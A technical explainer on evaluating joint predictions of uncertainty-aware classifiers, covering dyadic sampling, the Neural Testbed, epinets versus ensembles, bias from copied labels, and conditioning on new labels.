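The bag holds $M$ coins. Each has its own unknown probability of heads, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A test consists of repeatedly drawing a coin at random, flipping it and putting it back. Before any flips, the right marginal prediction is 0.5 for every coin, so the product of marginals is wrong only if a coin is drawn more than once. After one head, the probability that the same coin lands heads again is 2/3.

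With 1,000 coins, ten draws include a repeated coin only 4.4% of the time. The average loss of the product of marginals is therefore just 0.0025 nats higher than that of ideal Bayesian reasoning, and both are about 1.93 nats worse than the true label process. A researcher would need about 3,000 batches for the 0.0025-nat difference to reach twice its standard error. Yet the product of marginals would be useless for finding a coin that usually lands heads, because its predictions don't change after a flip.

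Osband and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most of order $\tau^3/M$ when the number of draws $\tau$ is small compared with $M$. The probability of any repeat is about $\tau^2/2M$, and when there is one, the excess loss is at most $\tau \ln 2$, the model's entire loss. The bound follows from multiplying the two. For ten draws from 1,000 coins, this argument gives a bound of 0.31 nats, about 120 times the actual excess loss.

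The chain rule of mutual information explains why the excess is so small. Let $\mathcal E$ be the unknown label process. For an ideal reasoner, the joint KL loss against the true process is

$$d^{\tau} = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} I\big(Y_t;\, \mathcal E \,\big|\, \text{earlier inputs and labels in the batch},\, X_t\big).$$

The sum of the marginal losses has the same terms, but without conditioning on the earlier inputs and labels. The two totals differ only if some labels in the batch give information about later ones. In the bag of coins, draw $t$ has a chance of about $(t-1)/M$ of matching an earlier draw, and a match contributes 0.057 nats. Summing over $\tau$ draws gives an excess of about $0.057\,\tau(\tau-1)/2M$, which grows with the square of $\tau$.

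Larger batches help slowly. It takes 38 draws from 1,000 coins for a repeat to become more likely than not. With 100 draws, the excess is still only about 0.28 nats, compared with a total loss of about 19. (The paper suggests that a $\tau$ growing with the cube of $M$ may be enough. This seems to be a slip, since the theorem only rules out a $\tau$ far below the cube root of $M$.)

The same problem arises for neural networks when their inputs have many dimensions. Suppose that two inputs have related labels only if they fall in the same tenth of the range on every dimension. Inputs with three dimensions are then like a bag of 1,000 coins, and inputs with six are like a bag of a million. In a batch of ten random draws from the larger bag, the chance of drawing any coin more than once is less than 1 in 20,000.

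### Repeating a single input

Filling each batch with copies of one input, which Osband and colleagues call monadic sampling, would fix this by making the labels as closely related as possible. But the test would then miss a model that wrongly treats different inputs as related. For example, suppose a model treats every flip as coming from the same coin of unknown bias, even when the coins differ. Its joint prediction is perfect whenever a batch contains a single coin. But after a head from one coin, it also raises the probability of heads for all the others to 2/3, so it can never predict that one coin is more likely than another to land heads.

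The following table gives the excess loss of both bad models over ideal reasoning, in nats, for three kinds of batch:

| Batch of ten flips | Treats all flips as independent | Treats all coins as one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random draws from 1,000 coins | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| One coin, ten times | 1.08 | 0 |
| Two coins, five times each | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Batches of flips from randomly chosen coins penalize a model for predicting false dependence between flips, but barely reward it for predicting real dependence. If all the flips in a batch come from one coin, the test rewards the model for predicting real dependence but barely penalizes false dependence. Batches of flips from two coins heavily penalize both false and missed dependence, and about 14 such batches are enough to detect that a model treats all flips as independent.

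### Dyadic sampling

Dyadic sampling applies the two-coin idea to any set of inputs. A program does the following:

1. Draw two inputs at random. These are the anchor points.
2. Fill a batch of $\tau$ places, usually ten, by picking one of the two anchors at random for each place.
3. Get a label for each place.
4. Compute the joint log loss of the model's prediction for the whole batch.
5. Repeat with new anchors, and average the losses.

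When a batch has ten places, there is only about a 1 in 500 chance that it contains only one of the two anchors. Almost every batch therefore tests both whether the model links labels of the same input and whether it wrongly links labels of different inputs. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues split the test images into pairs and built a batch of ten from each pair, which was faster than drawing new anchors every time.

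### Logistic regression

To check that the problem was not peculiar to coins, Osband and colleagues turned to logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Each input $x$ is a list of $D$ independent standard normal numbers, and so is the unknown list of weights $\phi$. The probability of label 1 is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\phi^\top x/\rho)},$$

where the temperature $\rho$ is 0.01. At this setting the labels are almost deterministic, and depend on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. (The printed formula multiplies by $\rho$, but only division fits the paper's description of 0.01 as a strong signal.)

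They compared three models without any training data:

- The **uniform** model gives every label a probability of 0.5, independently of the others.
- The **marginal** model draws one random number and multiplies it by the length of each input to get a score. Its prediction for any one input is right, and so is its joint prediction for copies of that input. But it gives different inputs the same label almost every time.
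- The **prior** model draws a list of weights from the true prior and uses it for the whole batch, which is the best possible prediction.

The uniform, marginal and prior models all have perfect marginal predictions. With random batches of ten, the joint score could not distinguish the uniform model from the prior model above 100 dimensions. With monadic batches, it could not distinguish the marginal model from the prior model. With dyadic batches, the prior model scored best in every dimension tested.

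In 100 dimensions, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so learning the label of one typically moves the probability for the other from 50% to only about 53% or 47%, a gain of 0.002 nats. If the second input is a copy of the first, the gain is 0.69 nats. On a dyadic batch, the prior model loses about 1.4 nats because it is uncertain about only one label per anchor. The uniform model treats all ten labels as independent and loses 6.9. The marginal model loses 0.7 nats if the anchors have the same label but about 14 if they don't, for an average of about 7.

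Osband and colleagues also tried much larger random batches. In five or more dimensions, even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not separate the uniform and prior models by a factor of two, but dyadic batches of ten inputs did.

That result probably comes more from computation than from a lack of related inputs. In five dimensions, a flat boundary through the origin can divide 40 points in at most 184,342 ways, out of about 1.1 trillion combinations of labels. With exact joint probabilities, the prior model's loss on 40 inputs would therefore be at most about 12 nats, compared with 28 for the uniform model. But the researchers estimated joint probabilities by averaging over sampled functions, and reported using 10,000 of them. With 10,000 inputs, even the best of these functions is likely to get hundreds of labels wrong, so the prior model looks far worse than it is. A dyadic batch also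 avoids this problem, because about a quarter of the sampled functions get both anchors right.

### Neural networks in 100 dimensions

Osband and colleagues also extended *The Neural Testbed* from two dimensions to 10 and 100. A random network with two hidden layers generated the labels for each problem, and the number of training examples ranged from one to 1,000 per dimension. They tuned seven methods, including ensembles, dropout and stochastic-gradient MCMC.

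In 100 dimensions, the joint scores on ten random inputs were statistically indistinguishable from the marginal scores, as Wang, Sun and Grosse had found with their own models. Dyadic batches of ten clearly separated the same methods and ranked them in roughly the same order as random batches had in two dimensions. That two-dimensional ranking had closely tracked how well the methods performed when learning through a series of choices, even with high-dimensional inputs.

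The choice of batch also affected how useful prior functions appeared. These are fixed random networks that keep the particles of an ensemble apart. On random batches, their benefit seemed to disappear as the number of dimensions grew. Earlier tests in two dimensions had found a significant benefit only with 30 or fewer training examples. On dyadic batches, prior functions made a large difference in high dimensions too. They still helped most when data were scarce, but the amount of data that counted as scarce grew with the number of dimensions.

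Later researchers have used dyadic batches for numerical labels. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, used batches of ten to compare uncertainty methods for regression. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* tested epinets with different prior functions on artificial data with 1 to 64 dimensions. The epinets had similar marginal losses, but those with well-chosen prior functions made better joint predictions in tests that used a variation on dyadic sampling. The best prior function was a network trained to imitate random functions of the expected kind.

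### Whether pairs are enough

At least two anchors are needed to expose both mistakes, but two might miss dependence among three or more inputs. Osband and colleagues argue that this cannot happen with Gaussian processes, because a Gaussian distribution is determined by its means and covariances, and each covariance involves only two inputs. With enough copies of each anchor, the noise in the labels averages out, and the dyadic score measures how far the model's distribution over the two function values is from the correct one. If that distribution is correct for every pair of inputs, the model's joint distribution over the function values at all the inputs is also correct.

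The argument requires a finite set of inputs, Gaussian noise and a large enough batch. It also requires accurate predictions for every pair of inputs, but the score is an average over pairs. With 1,000 possible inputs, a given pair of different inputs comes up once in 500,000 batches, so the excess loss on that pair could be as high as 500 nats even if the average is 0.001 nats.

For other distributions, pairs may not be enough. Suppose three inputs have labels 0 or 1, and the plausible combinations are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely. Any two of the labels are independent, but together they determine the third. A model that assigns equal probability to all eight combinations would get a perfect dyadic score, yet its loss on all three inputs together would be 0.69 nats higher than necessary. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that some models could do very well on dyadic batches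 and very poorly on large random ones, and present the method as a practical heuristic.

Dyadic batches are easier for small ensembles than batches of ten different inputs. With two possible labels, ten different inputs have 1,024 label combinations, which an ensemble of ten particles cannot cover. A dyadic batch has only two different inputs, so without label noise only four combinations can occur, and ten particles will usually cover them all. Someone who needs predictions for ten related but different inputs should therefore also test on such batches.

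A more common problem is that two random anchors are rarely similar. A model could keep a separate unknown for every distinct input, so that no label affects its prediction for any other input. In the 100-dimensional logistic regression, this model's dyadic loss would be only about 0.002 nats above the best possible score of about 1.4, even though it hadn't learned that similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Wang, Sun and Grosse's batches of highly correlated inputs would reveal this failure.

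### Exact repeats and augmented images

Someone could also write a program to exploit exact repeats. It could take any ordinary classifier, predict once for each distinct image, and assume that all copies have the same label. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on both anchors, this rule cuts the loss on a batch of ten from 2.23 nats to 0.45 without improving the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty.

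In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design such a "cheating" agent, and respond with augmented dyadic sampling. They randomly crop and flip every image in the batch, so that no two are identical, and give each altered image the label of its original. A model now has to predict that altered versions of the same image probably share a label. On ImageNet, every method had higher joint losses than with exact copies, but the comparison between methods changed little, and the epinet still did far better than large ensembles.

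This only partly solves the problem. A program that matched altered images to their originals could still apply the same rule. Cropping and flipping also create just one kind of similarity. Two crops of one photograph of a dog share its lighting, background and pose, whereas two photographs of the same breed may share none of these. A model could link the crops correctly and still be wrong about how its errors on different photographs are related. A crop may also leave out the object that the label describes.

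### Copied labels

Both versions of dyadic sampling leave a problem with the labels. In the artificial tests, the program draws a new label each time an input appears, so an ambiguous input can get different labels within one batch. Real test sets usually have only one recorded label per image, and the test copies it to every repeat, so even an ambiguous image gets the same label each time.

Suppose that people split evenly between two labels for an image, and that the image appears five times in a batch. A model that correctly treats each label as a fair coin flip gives the five identical labels a probability of 1/32. A model that wrongly attributes all the doubt to its own ignorance expects the labels to match, and gives them a probability of 1/2. The copied labels always match, so the wrong model wins. If five different people labelled the image, the result would be reversed, as this table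 of average losses in nats shows:

| Model's view of the ambiguous image | One label copied five times | Labels from five people |
|---|---|---|
| Every label is a fair coin flip | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Either 90% or 10% of people choose the first label | 1.22 | 4.59 |
| Everyone chooses the same label | 0.69 | Infinite |

This problem is inferred from the design of the test, and Osband and colleagues do not report measuring its effect. They say that using fixed labels amounts to assuming that each input has one possible label. They consider this assumption reasonable for their datasets because an ordinary network predicts most of the held-out labels correctly, which would be impossible if the labels were mostly random.

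High accuracy limits the problem but does not remove it. If an image's labels have entropy $H$ and the recorded label is a random draw from them, a model that predicts the exact label probabilities has an average loss of $kH$ over $k$ copies. A model with the same marginal predictions that treats all uncertainty as epistemic has an average loss of only $H$. Ahdritz and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.17 for the repeatedly labelled photographs of CIFAR-10H. On a dyadic batch of ten, the first model would therefore lose about 1.7 nats and the second about 0.34. Differences of this size could change a ranking and mislead researchers who tune their methods on the joint score.

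Human labels show that such a model would be wrong. On CIFAR-10H, *Experts Don't Cheat* tested a "naive" method that assumes each image has a single correct label and treats all doubt as epistemic. The method estimated a squared error of 0.142 in its predicted probabilities, but the actual error was 0.065. By contrast, the ensemble and the epinet in the same experiment estimated far too little error. Scoring them on copied labels would reward them for attributing more of their doubt to ignorance. This would improve their estimates at first, but the reward would continue even after they attributed too much.

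### How often images are ambiguous

CIFAR-10H comes from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), which collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared these judgments with the predictions of eight image classifiers. People were unanimous on 35.7% of the images, while the classifiers were unanimous on 83.5%. On about half of the images, the classifiers all agreed and the people did not.

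These figures overstate how many images are ambiguous. With 51 people labeling each image, one stray click is enough to prevent unanimity. If every image were clear but each person chose a wrong label 2% of the time, people would be unanimous on about 36% of the images, almost exactly the observed share. Agreement among eight classifiers is also a much easier standard to meet than agreement among 51 people.

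Singh and Pakrashi's other dataset, FER+, gives stronger evidence. It contains photographs of faces, and up to ten people chose the emotion in each. They were unanimous on 28% of the test images. If careless mistakes were the only cause of disagreement, each person would have to be wrong about 12% of the time. People also tended to disagree in particular ways, such as confusing sadness or contempt with a neutral expression. Copied labels would therefore distort a joint test much more on facial expressions than on handwritten digits, where most images have an obvious answer.

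### Tests with several human labels

The direct solution is to give each repeat a label from a different person, and CIFAR-10H has enough labels for this. A program could draw two images, fill ten places with them as usual, and give each place a different person's label for its image. The fair-coin model would then score better on an ambiguous image, and a rule that gives every copy the same label would fail whenever people disagreed.

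Existing tests with repeated labels, such as the pairs of answers in *Experts Don't Cheat*, cover part of this. Ahdritz and colleagues adjusted a classifier's predictions using half of CIFAR-10H and tested them on the other half. The classifier's estimates of human disagreement became more accurate as they used more labels per image, and using more than two helped significantly. But both tests concern one image at a time.

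Paplhám and colleagues also scored one image at a time, but on a wider range of data. Besides CIFAR-10H, they used eight datasets with several labels per image, including microscopy, plankton and tree species, and a set of faces whose ages several people had guessed. On most of these datasets, the images with the highest total expected loss also had the most avoidable error, so a method could do well without separating ambiguity from ignorance. They call for new datasets with repeated labels on which total expected loss and avoidable error rank the images differently.

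If nobody can label the same input twice, similar inputs with separately recorded labels may serve instead. *JUCAL* points out that different labels on identical inputs prove some uncertainty is aleatoric, but that identical inputs are rare in practice. Models usually infer aleatoric uncertainty from different labels on nearly identical inputs, assuming that the label probabilities change little between them. A joint test could make the same assumption and use, for example, several photographs of one animal, labelled by different people. Each photograph would have its own label, unlike crops of a single photograph, and the set would also test how a model links similar but not identical inputs.

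## Which methods make good joint predictions

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues compared seven methods on artificial problems for which they knew the true probability of every label. Each input was two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each label was 0 or 1. For each problem, a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units generated the labels. The training sets had 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 examples, and a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 set how noisy the labels were. They drew ten problems for each of the 21 combinations of size and temperature, and scored marginal predictions for single random test inputs and joint predictions for ten at a time. They tuned every method to minimize its marginal loss plus a tenth of its joint loss.

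These are the average scores, with the KL losses in nats against the true label process:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Marginal loss | Joint loss, order 10 | Joint loss minus ten times marginal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 | +0.08 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 | +0.08 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 | +0.07 |
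| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 | +0.09 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 | −0.19 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 | −0.28 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 | −0.27 |

The first three columns of scores give little reason to prefer any method. Someone choosing by calibration error would have picked the single network and ranked the ensemble with prior functions last, even though it had the second-best joint score.

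The last column should be zero for the single network. Its joint prediction is a product of marginals, so its expected joint loss is exactly ten times its marginal loss, or 1.29 nats. The reported figure is 6% higher, and the paper does not explain why. Rounding accounts for at most 0.005 of the 0.077 nats. Sampling error could account for the rest if the two orders used different random problems. If the marginal loss varies between problems of the same kind with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 210 problems has a standard error of 0.007, or 0.07 for ten labels, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.1. Sampling error would be a much less plausible explanation if both scores came from the same trained networks.

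The plain ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop show nearly the same excess, so its cause probably affects all the methods and matters little for comparing them. Relative to the single network, these three gained at most about 0.01 nats from predicting dependence between labels. The hypermodel gained 0.27 nats, and MCMC and the ensemble with prior functions each gained 0.35.

MCMC led the ensemble with prior functions by 0.068 nats. Ten times the difference between their marginal losses is 0.07 nats, so the lead came from MCMC's marginals. The two did equally well on dependence alone, though MCMC took far more computation.

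Osband and colleagues plotted several members of a plain ensemble and of an ensemble with prior functions on one problem to show the effect of prior functions. The members of the plain ensemble had almost the same boundary between the two labels. The boundaries varied much more with prior functions, although the average predictions of the two ensembles mostly agreed. The difference between the ensembles' scores also grew with the order of the prediction.

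### Advantages built into the test

The test favored prior functions. For the ensemble, Osband and colleagues drew them from the same distribution as the networks that generated the labels, which nobody could do with real data. The hypermodel's prior was only similar to the generator, and the hypermodel gained less, though it also differs from an ensemble in other ways. The single network also had an advantage because it shared the generator's architecture. Osband and colleagues suggest that this match, together with tuning for log loss, may explain why no method was better calibrated than the single network.

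The average gain of 0.35 nats also depends on the choice of training-set sizes. Four of the seven sizes are 30 examples or fewer, the range in which prior functions made a significant difference with two-dimensional inputs. If the whole gain came from those four sizes, it would be about 0.6 nats there and zero with 100 or more examples. A user with 1,000 examples of such simple inputs would then have no reason to add prior functions.

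Osband and colleagues also tried nearest neighbors, random forests and a Gaussian process with a learned kernel. All three did worse than the methods in the table. The first two cannot represent dependence between labels.

### Tests on bandits

Osband and colleagues tested whether joint scores predict good decisions by using the same kind of random network to create bandit problems. Each problem had 1,000 actions, each represented by a list of 50 numbers. When an agent chose an action, its reward was the network's label for that action, 0 or 1. The agents made 50,000 choices by Thompson sampling, each time drawing one function from the model and taking the action with the highest predicted reward under that function.

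Only the model differed between agents. The researchers kept the settings they had tuned on two-dimensional inputs, but weakened the penalty on large weights as data accumulated. They left out MCMC because it requires too much computation. An agent with a single network has only one function to draw, so it always takes the action it predicts is best, even if it has little data on the other actions.

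Total regret correlated strongly with the Testbed's joint scores but not significantly with its marginal scores. The same was true in smaller problems, both those with 40 actions of two numbers each and those with 200 actions of ten numbers each.

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 numbers per action and included the epinet, which had the lowest average regret throughout. They also tested the methods on bsuite, a collection of small tasks in which an agent learns from rewards over many steps. Performance again correlated with joint scores but not with marginal scores. Ensembles with and without prior functions performed similarly on most of these tasks, but those with prior functions did much better on tasks that required exploration.

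The lack of correlation between marginal scores and regret is weaker evidence than it seems, because the marginal losses of the six methods in the first bandit experiment ranged only from 0.128 to 0.130. With so little variation, a correlation could appear only if tiny differences had a large effect on regret. The experiment shows that methods with nearly equal marginal losses can make very different decisions, but it leaves open whether better marginals would help.

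The correlation between joint scores and regret also depends on few independent comparisons. Four of the six methods have joint losses between 1.35 and 1.38, while the two with prior functions have losses of 1.02 and 1.11. The correlation could therefore reflect some other benefit of prior functions. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds doesn't rule this out, because it adds no new methods. A stronger test would vary the joint score within one method, for example by changing the scale of its prior functions, and check whether regret changed too.

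### Other label generators and real data

Osband and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the network that generated the labels. They tried seven activation functions (the nonlinear step that each unit applies) and five widths, from 5 to 100 units per layer, without retuning the methods. Joint scores were highly correlated across generators, and so was regret. Marginal scores were highly correlated only between similar generators, and the order of the methods sometimes reversed between very different ones. Such reversals are unsurprising among methods that were almost tied. The check is fairly narrow because every generator was a random network with two hidden layers.

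In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband and colleagues extended the test to ten real datasets, ranging from 120 training examples of iris flowers to 240,000 handwritten digits. The others included wine ratings, credit records, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They chose datasets that suit networks with two hidden layers, which ruled out ImageNet. They trained the seven methods on 10, 100, 1,000 and all of the examples, tuned each method separately for every dataset and training-set size, and scored joint predictions on dyadic batches of ten.

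Again, the methods differed greatly in their joint predictions but not significantly in their marginal ones. The joint scores on real data had a correlation of 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99) with those on the Testbed. The correlation remained when the researchers counted only the full training sets, and it appeared in each dataset separately, though it was not statistically significant for the iris data.

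This result reduces the concern about exact prior functions, because methods that did well with the right prior also did well without it, on data such as wine ratings and credit records that no random network generated. However, the correlation is less certain than the published interval suggests. If each of the seven methods counts as one observation, the standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 runs from 0.64 to 0.99. Five of the ten datasets also consist of handwritten characters, so the datasets are not ten unrelated tests. And because the test copies one recorded label to every repeat, it favors methods that represent uncertainty as ignorance rather than ambiguity.

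Osband and colleagues also compared many settings of the methods. Settings that did better on the Testbed generally did better on real data, and the relationship was stronger for joint scores than for marginal ones. They do not recommend using the Testbed to tune a method for real data, but say that doing so would work better on average than choosing settings by chance.

### ImageNet

The largest comparison, in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, uses ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 50, 101, 152 or 200 layers. Osband and colleagues attached an epinet to each trained ResNet. They also built ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 separately trained ResNets. They present the losses as graphs, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the exact differences between them.

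The epinet barely changed the classification error or the marginal log loss. A larger ResNet improved both more than an ensemble with the same number of parameters did. But on dyadic batches of ten images, a ResNet with an epinet had a much lower joint log loss than the ensemble of 100, although it had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members combined. Even a few draws of the epistemic index improved on the ResNet alone. Smaller ResNets showed the same overall pattern on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

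The researchers also scored four published methods from Uncertainty Baselines, an open-source collection:

| Method | Marginal predictions | Joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MIMO, which trains one network to act as several | Better than a single ResNet | No gain beyond that from better marginals |
| Dropout, with ten passes per prediction | Slightly better log loss | Noticeably better than a single ResNet, but worse than an ensemble with the same prediction cost |
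| SNGP, whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process | Less accurate than the other methods | Worse than an ensemble of ten, even with an extra temperature setting |
| Heteroscedastic network, which learns how noisy the labels are at each input | Similar to the other methods | Close to the ensemble of 100 |

The epinet did much better than all four. The strong result for the heteroscedastic network is odd, because its designers meant it to represent noise in the labels, not ignorance about the right function. Osband and colleagues note that its formula is a special case of the epinet's, and leave the connection for later work.

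Copied labels may partly explain this. A heteroscedastic network adds random amounts to the scores. If a program uses the same random draw for every copy of an image, the model predicts that the copies' labels will match, as they always do in this test.

### Why the epinet's lead is so large

Because of how the batches are designed, models with identical marginal predictions can have very different joint losses. As the rule for exploiting exact repeats showed, a model that expects every copy of an image to have the same label can have a fifth of the joint loss of one that treats all ten labels as independent.

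An example with one image and five copies of its label shows how an epinet could outperform a hundred networks. In one model, every plausible function gives the recorded label a probability of 0.8. In another, 80% of the functions give it 0.99 and the rest give it almost zero. The marginal predictions are 0.80 and 0.79, so their losses are nearly equal. But the first model gives the five matching labels a joint probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the second gives them 0.8 × 0.99⁵, or 0.76, so the joint losses are 1.12 and 0.27 nats.

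If the members of a plain ensemble all hedge in the same way, they may resemble the first model, and adding more members then does little to improve the joint score. The second model is better if the image has one right label that the training data were not enough to determine, while the first is better if one person in five really would choose a different label.

The ImageNet comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the epinet, because the epinet had prior functions and the ensembles did not. An ensemble of ten with prior functions might have performed differently. In the bsuite tasks, where both had prior functions, the epinet and the ensembles performed similarly, but the epinet used far less computation. The evidence that an epinet uses less computation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predicts better than an ensemble with prior functions.

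An epinet also needs tuning. On ImageNet, its scores worsened quickly when the prior functions were too large, and on bsuite it was more sensitive than other methods to the scale of the rewards.

The same group designed the epinet, the Testbed and dyadic sampling. In the Testbed comparison, they adjusted the epinet's weight penalty and prior scale to the amount of data and noise. For the rival methods, they used settings from their own earlier tuning. They published their code, so others can check these choices.

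*Experts Don't Cheat*, a paper from a different group, reports less favorable results for the epinet. In an experiment with several human labels per image, the epinet greatly underestimated its own error, and its estimate was more accurate than that of an eight-member ensemble only on the harder images. However, the experiment did not test joint predictions across different images.

### The conflict over plain ensembles

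The results of *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* and the Testbed differ mainly on plain ensembles. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, they came a close second to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), but on the Testbed a plain ensemble was only 0.011 nats better than a single network. A form of MCMC came first in both comparisons, and dropout and Bayes by Backprop did poorly in both.

The choice of reference model doesn't explain this result. Wang and colleagues computed their cross-normalized likelihood using each of the seven models in turn as the source of the shared marginals, then averaged the ranks. The order of the methods was fairly consistent across reference models.

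Wang and colleagues also used each method to choose which labels to collect, then measured the accuracy of a separate model trained on those labels. This model was the same for every method, so differences in its accuracy came from the choice of labels. Ensembles were again among the best, along with HMC, Gaussian processes and functional Bayesian networks. In general, choosing labels with the most accurate model worked better than choosing them with the model that would make the predictions.

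Differences in the amount of data make the conflict harder to explain. Wang and colleagues trained on only 20% of each dataset, and plain ensembles appeared weakest on the Testbed when data were scarce. Yet the ensemble did well on both the five small datasets and the three large ones, though its average rank was a little worse on the small ones (2.03 versus 1.70).

A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues tested neither an ensemble with prior functions nor a single network that treats labels as independent. Ensembles did better than dropout and two variational methods, but without the missing comparisons we can't tell how much of the possible gain they achieved. If an ensemble achieved a tenth of that gain and dropout none, the ensemble would rank higher on every dataset and still be barely better than a single network.

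### The pattern and the amount of disagreement

A more complete explanation may be that the predictions of a plain ensemble's members differ in roughly the right pattern but by too little. Correlation measures the pattern of these differences but not their size. If every member's predictions moved nine-tenths of the way toward the ensemble's average, the correlation between the members' predictions at any two inputs would stay the same, but the joint prediction would become almost a product of marginals.

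Ensemble A from the first section, whose two members gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, shows how much this matters. Suppose that its joint prediction is correct, and that a second ensemble has the same pattern but gives 0.6 and 0.4:

| Prediction | Correlation between the two inputs' probabilities | Chance that both labels are 1 | Expected joint loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A (correct) | 1 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
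| Same pattern, less disagreement | 1 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| Product of marginals | None | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The second ensemble has a perfect correlation and perfect marginals, yet it achieves only 0.02 of the 0.22 nats available. A metacorrelation test would not detect the problem, but XLL might detect part of it, because label noise also affects the correlation matrix. If the members disagree little compared with the noise, the predicted correlation between the labels will be too low.

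The difference between regression and classification could have a similar effect. In regression, if two members predict values of 4 and 6, the whole difference counts as disagreement. In classification with two labels, if one member scores the first label 4 higher than the second and another member scores it 6 higher, they give the first label probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998. The softmax function removes most of the disagreement except near the boundary between labels, and the members of the plain ensemble on the Testbed had nearly the same boundary.

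Some of the tasks also depend more than others on how much the ensemble members disagree. Choosing informative labels depends largely on which inputs' predictions vary together. Thompson sampling needs the members to disagree about which action is best, because an agent won't try an action that no member prefers. An ensemble that captures which predictions vary together but has too little disagreement could therefore choose labels well and still explore poorly.

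*Experts Don't Cheat* provides some support for this explanation. The members of its ensemble disagreed far too little on the harder images, though that test covered only single inputs.

The main argument on the other side comes from Jain and Bates, who hold that ordinary ensembles capture most epistemic uncertainty. They prove a formula for the amount of disagreement that an ideal Bayesian model would show with a large amount of data. For two labels it is approximately

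$$I(x) \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the true probability of one label and $v$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it. If $v$ is 0.01, the disagreement is 0.020 nats when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.056 nats when $p$ is 0.9. The same doubt about a probability counts for more when the label itself is nearly certain.

They then prove that retraining a model on reweighted versions of the data gives the right amount of disagreement as the data grow. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data eventually determine a single best set of weights. The result does not extend to plain ensembles, whose members would not disagree at all if training always found those weights, as in linear regression. The case for plain ensembles therefore depends on the experiments, in which different seeds produced more disagreement than different versions of the data.

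A researcher could help settle the question by taking a plain ensemble on the Testbed, multiplying each member's deviation from the average score by a constant, and choosing the constant that gives the best joint loss on held-out data. If the members disagree in the right pattern but by too little, this should recover much of the 0.34-nat gap between the plain ensemble and the one with prior functions. If the pattern is wrong, scaling the deviations would help little, and only better prior functions would fix the problem.

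## Whether joint predictions update correctly on new labels

A joint prediction also determines how a model's predictions should change when new labels arrive. To update the prediction for an input $x$ after seeing labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, divide one joint probability by another:

$$\hat P(y \mid x,\ y_1,\dots,y_n) = \frac{\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_n,\,y)}{\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_n)}.$$

Joint predictions can be updated on new labels without further training, an operation called conditioning. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal propose testing a model by conditioning it on some new labels and checking whether its predictions improve as much as they would if the model were retrained on those labels.

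### Reweighting an ensemble

For an ensemble, conditioning gives more weight to the particles that predicted the new labels well. Suppose three particles start with equal weights, and the first input turns out to have label 1:

| Particle | Probability of label 1, first input | Probability of label 1, second input | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
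| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Each particle's new weight is its probability for the observed label divided by the total for all three particles, 1.5. The prediction for the second input rises from 0.50 to 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.69. The formula above also gives 0.69, which is the joint probability of two 1s, 0.343, divided by 0.5.

After several labels, each particle's weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities it assigns to them. The order of the labels therefore makes no difference, as *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) proves for ensembles with fixed members.

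Kirsch, Kossen and Gal use conditioning to explain when each kind of log loss is appropriate. Marginal log loss evaluates a model that stays fixed after training, while joint log loss evaluates one that updates after every label, because it adds up the losses of successive predictions, each conditioned on the labels before it. Someone who collects labels and then uses the model needs a hybrid of the two, which is the marginal loss on new inputs after conditioning on the collected labels.

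### Comparison with a retrained network

The test of conditioning has four steps:

1. Train a network on a set of labelled examples.
2. Condition its predictions on a few extra labels.
3. Train another network on the original and extra labels together.
4. Compare the log loss and accuracy of both on fresh test inputs.

With exact Bayesian inference, the two sets of predictions would be identical. A product of marginals would not change in step 2, so it would gain nothing from the extra labels. A rule that links only exact copies of an image has no advantage in this test, unlike in a dyadic batch, because the test images are not copies of the new ones.

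The retrained network's own predictions may be poor, so agreement with it would show only that a method is consistent with itself, not that the method is right.

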